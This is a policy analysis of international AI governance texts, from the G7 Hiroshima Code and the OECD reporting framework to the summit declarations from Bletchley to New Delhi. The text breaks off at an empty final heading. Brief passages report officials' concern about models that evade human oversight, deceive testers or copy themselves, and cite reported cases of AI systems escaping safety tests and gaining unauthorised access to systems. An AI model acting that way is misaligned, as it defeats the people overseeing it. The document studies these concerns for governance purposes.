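G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima Process in May 2023. By 13 October, ministers had agreed a draft and the European Commission was asking for comments, according to the Commission's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*. On 30 October the G7 (2023) leaders welcomed the final Guiding Principles and a longer Code of Conduct, called on developers to commit to the Code, and promised to review both documents. On 1 December, digital ministers added a version of the principles for all AI actors. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by Habuka and Socol de la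 Osa, describes the result as the first AI policy package agreed by the G7's leaders and a "promising signal of international alignment".

### Eleven actions for developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* have nearly the same eleven headings, and the Code adds detail under most of them. Little of the OECD's wording appears in either, so the table compares the texts' recommendations rather than their wording.

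| Feature | OECD principles, 2019 | G7 Code, 2023 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-bearer | All AI actors, including those who deploy or operate a system | Organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems" | Mixed: clearer but narrower |
| Verb | "Should" | "Should", "commit to", "endeavor to" and "are encouraged to" | Mixed |
| Scope | Any AI system, and the people its results affect | Fewer systems, many more named risks, little on people affected | Mixed |
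| Qualifiers | Mainly the context and the state of the art | "As appropriate" or a close variant about fifteen times, plus feasibility | Weaker |
| Follow-up mechanism | A committee reports on what governments have done | A promise of "monitoring tools and mechanisms" for organisations | Stronger for companies |

One advantage of addressing the Code to a narrower group is that a company that trains a leading model cannot easily claim it is meant for somebody else. Under the OECD text, the organisations behind a system can each say that another is responsible.

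The G7 wrote four times that organisations "commit" to something, although no company had signed the Code. Read literally, "commit" is firmer than "should", but it does not bind organisations that have not endorsed the Code. By contrast, in most of the action on personal data and intellectual property, the G7 only encourages organisations to do things.

### Testing, incidents and stolen models

In 2019 the OECD asked that AI systems not pose "unreasonable safety risk" but did not specify a method. Under the Code, developers should use internal and independent external tests, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They should test in secure environments at several points, "in particular before deployment and placement on the market".

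The code also says developers should consider a list of dangers more concrete than anything in the 2019 OECD text. The list includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The last item on the list is a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city".

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is unusually good at chemistry. Under the Code, it should first have outsiders test the model, look at whether the model would help someone make a weapon, and publish a report that might include the red-teaming results. But the company only commits to "devote attention" to these dangers "as appropriate", and the Code doesn't specify a test result that should stop the release. The Code rules out deploying systems in ways that pose "substantial risks", but the company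 decides what counts as substantial.

The clauses on incidents are looser. Developers should "work towards" reporting incidents and should share information with public authorities "as appropriate", while protecting intellectual property. The clauses set no deadline and do not define an incident. The G7 only encourages keeping records of reported incidents.

The code is firmest on security. Under the code, developers should restrict access to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. Developers should also watch for threats from their own staff and review their defences regularly. These clauses have few qualifiers, perhaps because companies already want to protect their most valuable property. Protecting the weights also benefits the public, since a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards.

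Content authentication was new as well. Developers should use watermarks or similar techniques so that people can identify AI-generated material, "where technically feasible".

One clause does reuse the OECD's wording, but in a weaker form. Under the 2019 principles, AI actors "should ensure traceability" of datasets, processes and decisions throughout a system's lifecycle. Under the Code, developers "should seek to enable traceability" of datasets, processes and decisions "made during system development", in support of testing. The G7 dropped the OECD's qualifiers about context and the state of the art, but it weakened "ensure" to "seek to enable" and left out the period after release, when most people harmed by a system would want the records.

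### Who can challenge a decision?

The Code has no clause on challenging a result. Its transparency reports are for "deployers and users", who should learn enough to interpret a system's output. If a bank turns down a loan application with the help of a leading model, the developer should inform the bank, which is the deployer, and its loan officer, who is the user. The Code does not mention the applicant, who should get information to contest the result under the OECD principle.

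Remedy and human oversight are missing too. The OECD's "capacity for human determination" has no counterpart. The nearest phrases are "human-centricity" and "human-centric AI", which do not give anyone the power to intervene. Nothing resembles the override clause the OECD added in 2024, and "explainability" appears only as a research topic. The OECD principles mention gender inequality once, while the two Hiroshima documents never mention gender, a smaller loss of the same kind that Cupać (2025) noticed in *The Gender Code*.

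The G7 kept some general protection. It says organisations should respect human rights and "due process", and private companies should act in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which cover remedy. A lawyer could use these references to argue for the loan applicant, but would need several steps to reach what the OECD said in one sentence.

The omissions have a reasonable defence. A model's developer often knows nothing about an individual loan. The G7 also wrote the Code to "build on" the OECD principles, which all seven countries had already signed, and the OECD duties therefore remain in place. But those duties are in a different document with different follow-up, and a company can now report on its alignment with the Code without mentioning appeals.

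### Seventeen days of editing

The G7 adopted the principles only seventeen days after the Commission opened its consultation on them. A Japanese government site hosts the consultation version, the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, so readers can compare it with the adopted text.

| Subject | Consultation draft | Final Guiding Principles | Code | Grade |
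|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Advanced AI systems" | "The most advanced AI systems" | As in the Principles | Weaker |
| External testing | "Independent external testing measures" | Same phrase | Same phrase, with secure settings and several checkpoints | Stronger in the Code |
| Unacceptable uses | Systems that "violate human rights" or "enable criminal misuse", among others | Drops "violate human rights" | Also changes "enable" to "promote" | Weaker |
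| Information to share | Risks, dangerous capabilities, attempts to get round safeguards | Adds "evaluation reports" | As in the Principles | Stronger |
| Risk management processes | "Throughout the AI lifecycle" | "Where feasible throughout the AI lifecycle" | As in the Principles | Weaker |
| Data that identifies AI content | "Without including user information" | "Need not include user information" | As in the Principles | Weaker for privacy |
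| Training data | "Controls and audits"; organisations "should commit" to safeguards | "Measures and protections"; organisations "are encouraged" to manage data quality | Similar | Weaker |

The G7 kept external testing, a likely target for cuts because it means letting outsiders examine an unreleased product. Only the words around it changed, such as "mixture" to "combination". The clause still lets the developer choose the outsiders and the questions they investigate.

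The clause on unacceptable uses was weakened more. Under the consultation draft, organisations should not develop or deploy "systems that violate human rights". Under the final text, they should not develop or deploy systems "in a way that" undermines democratic values, harms particular people or communities, or facilitates terrorism, among other things. This moved the restriction from what a company builds to how it builds and releases it. A firm that sells police software for picking out members of an ethnic minority in a crowd could argue that it developed the product harmlessly and the police misused it. This argument is weak, because the clause still covers systems that pose "substantial risks" to human rights, but it would have been harder to make under the draft.

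Another version from the same month, the G7's *International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), suggests the negotiators struggled with this sentence. It describes the systems as "used to commit human rights violations or abuses". Lawyers often reserve "violations" for states and "abuses" for companies and other private parties, so somebody may have objected that software cannot violate human rights. The phrase disappeared altogether instead.

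The Code's change from "enable" to "promote" is easier to justify. Almost any capable model enables some crime, for example by helping a fraudster write emails, so ordinary products would have been unacceptable under the draft wording. But the final Principles still use "enable", and G7 leaders welcomed both documents on the same day.

The edit on user information is easy to miss but serious for privacy. A watermark that omits the user's identity protects a dissident who makes a satirical video. Under the final wording, companies may choose whether to include that identity.

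After the consultation, the text still gave affected people no role in oversight. Davies's *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, written for the group Connected by Data, proposed an extra principle on involving "diverse affected communities in governance and oversight", but the final list still had eleven principles. Under the Code, organisations should work with community groups to identify "priority challenges", which concerns what AI could be used for rather than how it is overseen.

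### Back to all AI actors

The December 2023 extension again assigned duties, at least on paper, to the wide range of actors the OECD had covered. Under the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, the eleven principles should apply to everyone "when and as relevant and appropriate, in appropriate forms". Ministers acknowledged that only developers could follow some of the principles, but they didn't identify which ones.

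The G7 also wrote a twelfth principle, which says that AI actors should look for ways to improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, other people's. It also encourages them to share information about risks. For a hospital that uses a diagnostic model, this amounts to training its staff and reading the principles, which ministers encouraged all AI actors to "read and understand". The extension did not bring back the duties to explain a result or help someone contest it.

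Governments remained free to decide how to regulate. Under both October documents, jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to implementation "in different ways". The G7 also asked organisations to follow the Code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Both clauses had appeared almost word for word in the consultation draft. They allowed the European Union to pass a detailed law and the United States to pass none while both supported the same text. The alignment that Habuka and Socol de la Osa welcomed therefore covered what developers should do, with hardly anything on how governments should respond if developers don't do it.

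### Thirty-nine questions

The promised monitoring took more than a year to arrive. G7 ministers took it up in Trento in March 2024, and the OECD drafted a questionnaire. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested the questionnaire that summer, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The OECD launched the reporting framework in February 2025, at the Paris summit.

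*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the main independent study of reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), describes 39 questions under seven headings: identifying risk, managing risk and security, transparency, governance and incidents, content authentication, safety research, and wider human interests. Companies answer in their own words and at any length, and the OECD publishes their answers.

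Nineteen reports appeared in the first batch. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* gives 25 for the whole of 2025. Bogen and colleagues counted 24 by late November 2025, nine of them from Japan and seven from the United States. Their appendix lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as two tiny consultancies and a South Korean preparatory school. The school's report was 14 pages long, Anthropic's 10 and Microsoft's 60.

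Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral did not report in that round. No organisation from Britain, France or Italy did either, though these were three of the seven countries that wrote the Code. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the framework submitted anything.

Others could not take part, because the OECD accepts reports only from organisations in certain countries. The country must belong to the OECD or to the Global Partnership on AI, a related group of governments, or adhere to the OECD's AI Recommendation. This rule excludes Chinese developers. It also excluded organisations in 13 countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments had joined the G7's own group of supporters of the process.

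The OECD (2025) concluded from the first 20 reports that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" for evaluating and reducing risk. Bogen and colleagues were more critical, finding that most answers were general and hard to verify, and that most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Organisations described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores. About a third relied heavily on links to other pages, which a company can later change.

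The lack of detail was partly due to the questions. Many were phrased as "Does your organization do X?", so a company could answer that it had a privacy policy without explaining how it kept personal details out of training data. Some of the best-resourced developers, which the public watches most closely, gave less detail than smaller firms. The study's criticism is unlikely to reflect hostility to the industry, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon all fund its publisher, Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon by the time it appeared.

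The OECD released version 2.0 in late May 2026. It added tick-box answers to several questions, asked about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), and invited reports from companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. At the launch, the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete the new framework. By September, the OECD had received 31 reports. The OECD (2026) first asked for submissions by 1 September for its next analysis, but later moved the date to 15 January 2027.

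The new format has already produced better information. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* finds that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Of those 26, 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks and six do not, a kind of gap that the free-form answers of 2025 tended to hide. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach.

### Reporting or self-grading?

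Supporters of the framework can point out that it gets named companies to explain in public what they did, which no earlier text achieved. The OECD principles had asked companies to be transparent since 2019, but never asked this of a named company. Now a company has to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again within a year. According to *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participants said the process helped them build capacity and coordinate internally. Bogen and colleagues also found that writing a report can help a company clarify who is responsible for what and notice gaps. Salesforce made the commercial case for the framework in a post on the OECD's blog, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*.

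The objection is that companies assess themselves. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Being listed is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD may remove a company whose conduct contradicts its report, but without its own checks, it would probably have to learn of the breach from a journalist or a former employee. The rule also gives companies a reason to be vague, because their conduct is less likely to contradict a general description of their testing.

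Events outside the framework give the objection more weight. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) reported a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. The institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. The three highest-graded companies had filed reports in 2025 and the three failing ones had not, although DeepSeek was ineligible because it is Chinese. This pattern probably reflects which companies volunteer to report more than it reflects the effects of reporting. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place without having filed a report.

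Reporting has given customers and researchers answers that did not exist before, and version 2.0 makes those answers easier to compare. Almost all the evidence that reporting affects conduct comes from the companies themselves, and it is mostly about internal organisation. Nobody has shown that a developer delayed a release or ran an extra test because of the Code. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies disclose which parts of a report an outsider has audited, and this would help a good deal. An earlier University of Tokyo study found participants opposed to a milder form of pressure, ranking or scoring the reports.

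### From managing risk to adopting AI

The G7's stated purpose has shifted. In October 2023 it promised monitoring to help organisations "stay accountable". By 2024, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the task was to monitor "voluntary adoption" of the Code. By 2025, adoption meant using AI rather than following the Code. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline of G7 documents, includes "AI for Prosperity", the leaders' statement from that year's summit in Kananaskis, Canada. The statement was mainly about getting governments and small firms to use AI, and about supplying the energy for it.

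The same change appears between two nearly identical sentences in the OECD's launch announcements. In February 2025, Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said that companies could demonstrate their focus on "safety, accountability, and transparency", which would contribute to "responsible development, deployment and use" (ITEdgeNews, *OECD launches global framework to monitor application of G7 Hiroshima AI Code*). In May 2026, his deputy, Yasushi Masaki, said in the OECD announcement that organisations could demonstrate their focus on "security, accountability, and transparency", which would contribute to "the adoption of AI across industries, sectors and firms of all sizes".

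Someone evidently reused the old sentence and replaced "safety" and "responsible" on purpose. The change fits the new version's audience, because a small firm deciding whether to buy an AI product needs reassurance about suppliers more than a list of catastrophic risks. But two quotations in press releases are not policy, and the G7 had always cared about growth. Its 2023 texts already referred to "harnessing the opportunities of innovation".

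The rhetoric has changed, but the Code has not. In November 2026 the OECD was still directing readers to the 2023 text, which mentions self-replicating models. The questions about agents and the invitation to companies that only deploy AI came in through the questionnaire, which the OECD can revise without G7 leaders agreeing on new wording.

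## How did the AI summits' wording on safety change from Bletchley to New Delhi?

In November 2023, the governments at Bletchley warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced AI. In February 2026, nearly all of them endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that contains neither "safety" nor "risk". Between those summits, ministers in Seoul described dangerous systems more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley, but most of the loss of safety wording happened at the Paris summit in February 2025. In November 2026, a much smaller group of governments and companies restored a good deal of the missing wording.

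### What each summit kept

The table compares the official texts on four subjects. The quotations come from government-published copies: the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023); the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which includes all three Seoul documents; the Paris Statement posted by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025); the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026); and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

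| Text | Severe harm | Loss of human control | Developers' responsibility for testing | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "unintended issues of control" | A "particularly strong responsibility", including "safety testing" | A research network and a meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "severe risks", such as help with chemical or biological weapons | Systems that may "evade human oversight" | A "particular responsibility" for safety; governments promote outside evaluations | Proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit |
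| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, apart from noting companies' "voluntary commitments" | Other conferences; a UN dialogue and scientific panel |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing | Nothing | "industry-led voluntary measures" | "continued cooperation" |
| Paris, November 2026 | "serious harm" and "large-scale damages" | "loss of control" | Developers disclose risks and support outside evaluation "where appropriate" | Published test results and incident reporting, without a review date |

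At Bletchley, governments focused on "frontier" AI, meaning mainly general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. They worried about people misusing these models and about the models not doing what humans intend. The declaration makes developers responsible for safety testing, but it sets no standard for the tests and appoints nobody to review the results. It only "encourages" developers to be open about how they plan to handle dangerous capabilities.

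Some of the Bletchley wording came from an earlier G20 text. Its list of matters that need attention, from human rights to data protection, is almost the same as the list of eleven that G20 leaders had adopted in New Delhi less than two months earlier. The G20's "must be addressed" became "needs to be addressed", which makes no practical difference. The call for a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation also appears in both texts.

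On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing in more detail. According to the UK government's chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders from ten countries and the EU met executives from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and recognised the importance of working together. China had endorsed the main declaration but was not in this group. The same ten countries and the EU later agreed the Seoul Declaration.

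### How often the words appear

The next table shows how often each word appears per thousand words. The counts exclude titles, headings and the closing lists of signatories. "Safe" includes "safety" but not "safeguard", "innovation" includes "innovative", and "inclusive" includes "inclusivity" but not "including". The three Seoul documents count as one text.

| Text | Length in words | Safe | Risk | Innovation | Inclusive | Voluntary |
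|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | About 1,140 | 13 | 16 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 2,880 | 18 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 800 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | About 890 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Paris, November 2026 | About 880 | 8 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The word "risk" declined most sharply, from 18 uses in the Bletchley Declaration to one in the Paris Statement of 2025, which mentions only risks "to information integrity". In New Delhi, governments used "voluntary" ten times in a text of two or three pages.

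Counts like these show what a text is about but are a poor measure of how firm it is. The Seoul leaders' declaration uses "safe" and "safety" more often than the Bletchley declaration does, partly because it repeatedly mentions "AI safety institutes" and similar bodies, but it names no specific danger.

### What Seoul added

Almost all the detail that makes Seoul stronger than Bletchley is in the Ministerial Statement, the third and longest of the Seoul summit's documents. Leaders agreed the other two, the Seoul Declaration and an annexed Statement of Intent on safety science, on 21 May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the Ministerial Statement the next day. Anyone who compared only the Bletchley and Seoul declarations would miss that detail and conclude that Seoul had weakened the wording.

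The ministers introduced risk thresholds, which are levels fixed in advance at which the risk from a model would be severe unless somebody reduced it. Their one fairly clear example of a capability that could pose such a risk was giving meaningful help to "non-state actors" who want chemical or biological weapons. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society on thresholds, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit.

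The ministers in Seoul were also more exact about control than the Bletchley declaration had been. Bletchley's phrase "unintended issues of control" was broad enough to cover both a simple malfunction and a rogue system. In Seoul, ministers referred to a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. A model may be able to deceive its testers without tending to do so, so a developer has to test for capability and propensity separately. As a safeguard, ministers suggested "the capacity for meaningful human oversight", close to the wording the OECD had adopted nineteen days earlier.

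The ministers' statement is broader and more precise than Bletchley's, but its verbs are hardly firmer, since they are "recognize", "acknowledge", "note" and "plan". The ministers accepted a role in setting up frameworks for managing risk and in promoting outside evaluations, which nobody had done at Bletchley, but they did not promise to require either. The clause on developers became weaker, going from a "particularly strong responsibility" that included testing to a "particular responsibility" for safety in general.

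At Seoul, leaders also called "safety, innovation, and inclusivity" interrelated goals, and some form of that phrase appears five times in their nine paragraphs. In the Statement of Intent, they described safety as "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation", which makes safety sound like a means to innovation. The ministers organised their whole text around the three goals, with six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity.

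*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives and politicians talk, treats the addition of innovation to the agenda at Seoul as an early sign of the shift that followed in Paris. That is partly right, but governments had already endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach at Bletchley, and the Seoul summit made it more prominent. The ministers also described severe risks in more detail, even though the agenda had grown.

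China joined neither the leaders' nor the ministers' text at Seoul, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) says Seoul had the same 28 participants as Bletchley, but the names on the documents differ. Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and Mexico and New Zealand are new.

### Sixteen companies and a deadline

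The firmest promises in Seoul came from companies. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits them to assess risks before deploying a model, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and explain how they will stay below them. In the extreme case, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit.

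Suppose a company decides it would be intolerable for a model to be able to guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. Its testers find that the new model can do this, and that they can get around every filter the company adds. Under the commitments, the company should not release the model. No government had asked for anything this specific. But the company sets the threshold and judges whether the filters work, and governments help set thresholds only "as appropriate".

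Six of the sixteen companies had fully met the commitments when the deadline passed on 10 February 2025, according to the ITU's summary of grades given by The Midas Project, an American watchdog group. Four had partly met them, and six had fallen short. The group's press release, reprinted in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), names Meta, xAI and Mistral among the ten that did not fully meet the commitments. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus.

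Four more companies have joined the original sixteen signatories since Seoul, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by the time METR compiled its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Two of the twelve were latecomers, Nvidia and Magic, so ten of the original sixteen had published one. Of the remaining eight companies, Mistral, Zhipu and four others had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI on its own devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found eight companies in breach in November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories.

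A published framework can still leave a company a lot of freedom. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria, borrowed largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. Many commitments were so vague that an outsider could not predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Stelling and colleagues allow that this may be natural in such a young field, but it is a serious weakness in a promise that relies on publicity to be effective. The companies had also agreed in Seoul that outsiders should be able to tell when a model crosses a threshold, or at least that "it should be possible to assess" this.

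The governments had a deadline of their own. The Paris Statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the ministers' plan to propose some.

### Paris and the two refusals

The French hosts renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened its subject. Governments discussed energy use for the first time at one of these summits, called for avoiding "market concentration", and planned a network of observatories to study the effect of AI on jobs. They also backed a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. Their statement refers to human rights three times in about 800 words, a higher rate than in Bletchley's.

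The Paris summit statement covers safety in a paragraph near the end. In it, governments wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential", and noted the commitments companies had made there. They did not ask whether the companies had kept those commitments, although the deadline fell on the summit's opening day. The statement gives developers no responsibilities. It also omits severe harm and loss of control, which the Seoul text covered.

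This wording was ready before the leaders arrived. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), dated 4 February, shows officials preparing to approve the text by written procedure. Three days later, the Council circulated the text again in *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), "with a minor update in the title". Governments therefore had at least a few days to decide whether to sign a more or less fixed text.

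The Canadian copy of the Paris statement lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gives 61 countries, so a few probably joined late. China signed this time, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

*AI summitry growth beats safety*, an article from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, reports the American and British objections together, saying that the statement would slow innovation and did not do enough on security. The objection about innovation was mainly American, and the one about security was mainly British. Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation" in his speech at the summit and argued for seizing opportunities.

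Neither reason fully fits the text. The statement proposes no regulation, although it commits signatories to the UN dialogue. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, a comment from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green point out that the statement includes two aims Vance shared, fair competition and AI that helps workers. The British complaint is easier to check against the text, where "secure" appears twice, each time in a string of adjectives, and "security" never appears. Tasioulas and colleagues suspect that Britain had other motives, including a wish to stay close to Washington and a long-standing preference for lighter rules than the EU's. Their view gained some support a year later, when Britain endorsed a text with less on the dangers of advanced AI than the one it had turned down.

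### Who signed in New Delhi, and what

The embassy's list of endorsers contains 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) instead reported 89 countries and the EU, apparently counting the two organisations as countries and then adding the EU again. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 "countries and international organisations", which may include some that endorsed later.

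Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the embassy's list.

The declaration covers safety only in two paragraphs under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". Governments note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They recognise the importance of security, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks. The phrase "potential security aspects" is the closest reference to any danger, and there is no requirement to test AI systems.

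The declaration does not name Bletchley, Seoul or the 2025 Paris summit. It also omits the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, even though the UN designed them as its central venues for the subject. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) calls that omission "particularly striking".

The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration, as CEPA's article reports and a search of the text confirms. An AFP report carried in Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026), nevertheless describes the declaration as cautious about safety risks and gives surveillance, misinformation and newly created germs as examples. The declaration mentions none of these.

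The United States may have had the wording softened in the final hours. It had not signed the Paris Statement, and on the Friday of the New Delhi summit the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", TIME reported. The next day, the Indian government released the declaration with the United States among the signatories. According to the Oman Observer, India had held the text back for a day to collect as many signatures as possible.

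A published draft is evidence against last-minute softening. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a revised version dated 10 February, nine days before the summit text. Its two paragraphs on secure AI are identical to the final ones, and almost every other change is to spelling or grammar. The extra day brought in more signatories but no amendments. However, the draft had already been revised, so Washington or others may have shaped it earlier. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers from the American endorsement of the declaration, which is voluntary and non-binding, that Washington may support cooperation on those terms.

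The companies' commitments changed in the same way. In New Delhi they agreed to "Frontier AI Impact Commitments", which centre on data about how people use AI in practice. TIME reported that these commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' efforts to address risk. Their name is so similar to that of the Seoul commitments that a casual reader might take them for an update.

### A loss or a correction?

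Critics of the change think the summits abandoned the purpose that justified them. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, one contributor writes that people working on AI safety had expected new priorities in Paris but wrongly assumed that governments would respect the process begun at Bletchley. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes the G7's recent silence on many AI harms as part of the same retreat. The critics' argument is strongest on timing, because governments stopped writing about loss of control just as companies were building systems that act more independently and the promised thresholds and frameworks were due.

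Tasioulas and his Oxford colleagues call the change in Paris a "welcome shift" away from a rhetoric of AI safety centred on existential threats, and prefer the Paris Statement's attention to human rights, inclusion, sustainability and the future of work. eTrade for all, a site about digital trade and development, carried a similar defence that credited the summit with rebalancing the debate. At Bletchley, governments had only "encouraged", "noted" or "welcomed" efforts to help people already affected by AI, such as workers replaced by software. Tasioulas and colleagues still regard the Paris summit as a missed opportunity for democracies to agree on regulation.

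It is a fair description of the Paris Statement. The Bletchley Declaration is less narrow than its critics suggest, because its text covers housing, employment, justice, bias and privacy. But the agenda that governments set there focused on "frontier AI risk" and treated the other subjects as background. The Paris Statement gave those subjects more prominence.

A shift in focus from extreme dangers to everyday ones does not explain the New Delhi declaration's wording, because the declaration offers as little to someone refused a loan by an algorithm as to someone worried about a self-copying model. It does not contain the terms "human rights", "privacy", "bias", "discrimination", "accountability", "transparency", "oversight" or "harm".

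New Delhi did improve on earlier summits in its attention to who gets to use AI. Governments wrote about affordable computing, connectivity, training for workers and shared research infrastructure, and the endorsers include Ethiopia, Nepal, Bolivia and dozens of others that had no seat at Bletchley. A country with no frontier developers may well find a clause on access to computing more urgent than one on how those developers test their models. That is a good reason to add access, but it does not explain why testing was removed, and the Seoul ministers had covered both.

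The larger number of countries also explains little of the change in wording. CEPA's article describes the New Delhi text as deliberately broad so that everyone could endorse it. But two years and three months earlier, 26 of the countries that endorsed it had signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. Newcomers could have kept them from repeating that warning only by objecting to wording that China, India and Saudi Arabia had accepted at Bletchley, and there is no public record of such an objection. The change of government in Washington and the hosts' own interests seem more likely causes. TIME described both the Paris and New Delhi summits as part trade fair and part advertisement for the host's AI industry.

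The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns on AI safety, gave a milder verdict to AFP, calling the New Delhi commitments "not completely inconsequential".

### What went on outside the declarations

The technical work that started at Bletchley and Seoul continued whether or not leaders mentioned it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by more than 90 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in January 2025, as the Seoul ministers had hoped. The Paris Statement does not mention it. A second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in the same month as the New Delhi summit. In its foreword, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said the summit would showcase the report, but the summit's declaration does not mention it.

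The international network of government institutes that leaders at Seoul stated an "ambition to develop" also still exists, but its name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, no longer includes the word "safety". The institutes can compare methods and test the models that companies let them see, but they cannot replace a political commitment. The last two summit declarations contain nothing that would help an institute if a company refused it access.

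Some governments later wanted much more. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and possibly a new international body to set standards and verify compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they justified this by citing recent cases of AI systems escaping safety tests and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. They also revived the idea of thresholds, which would trigger a meeting of states if crossed. The signatories included Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India.

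### The second Paris text

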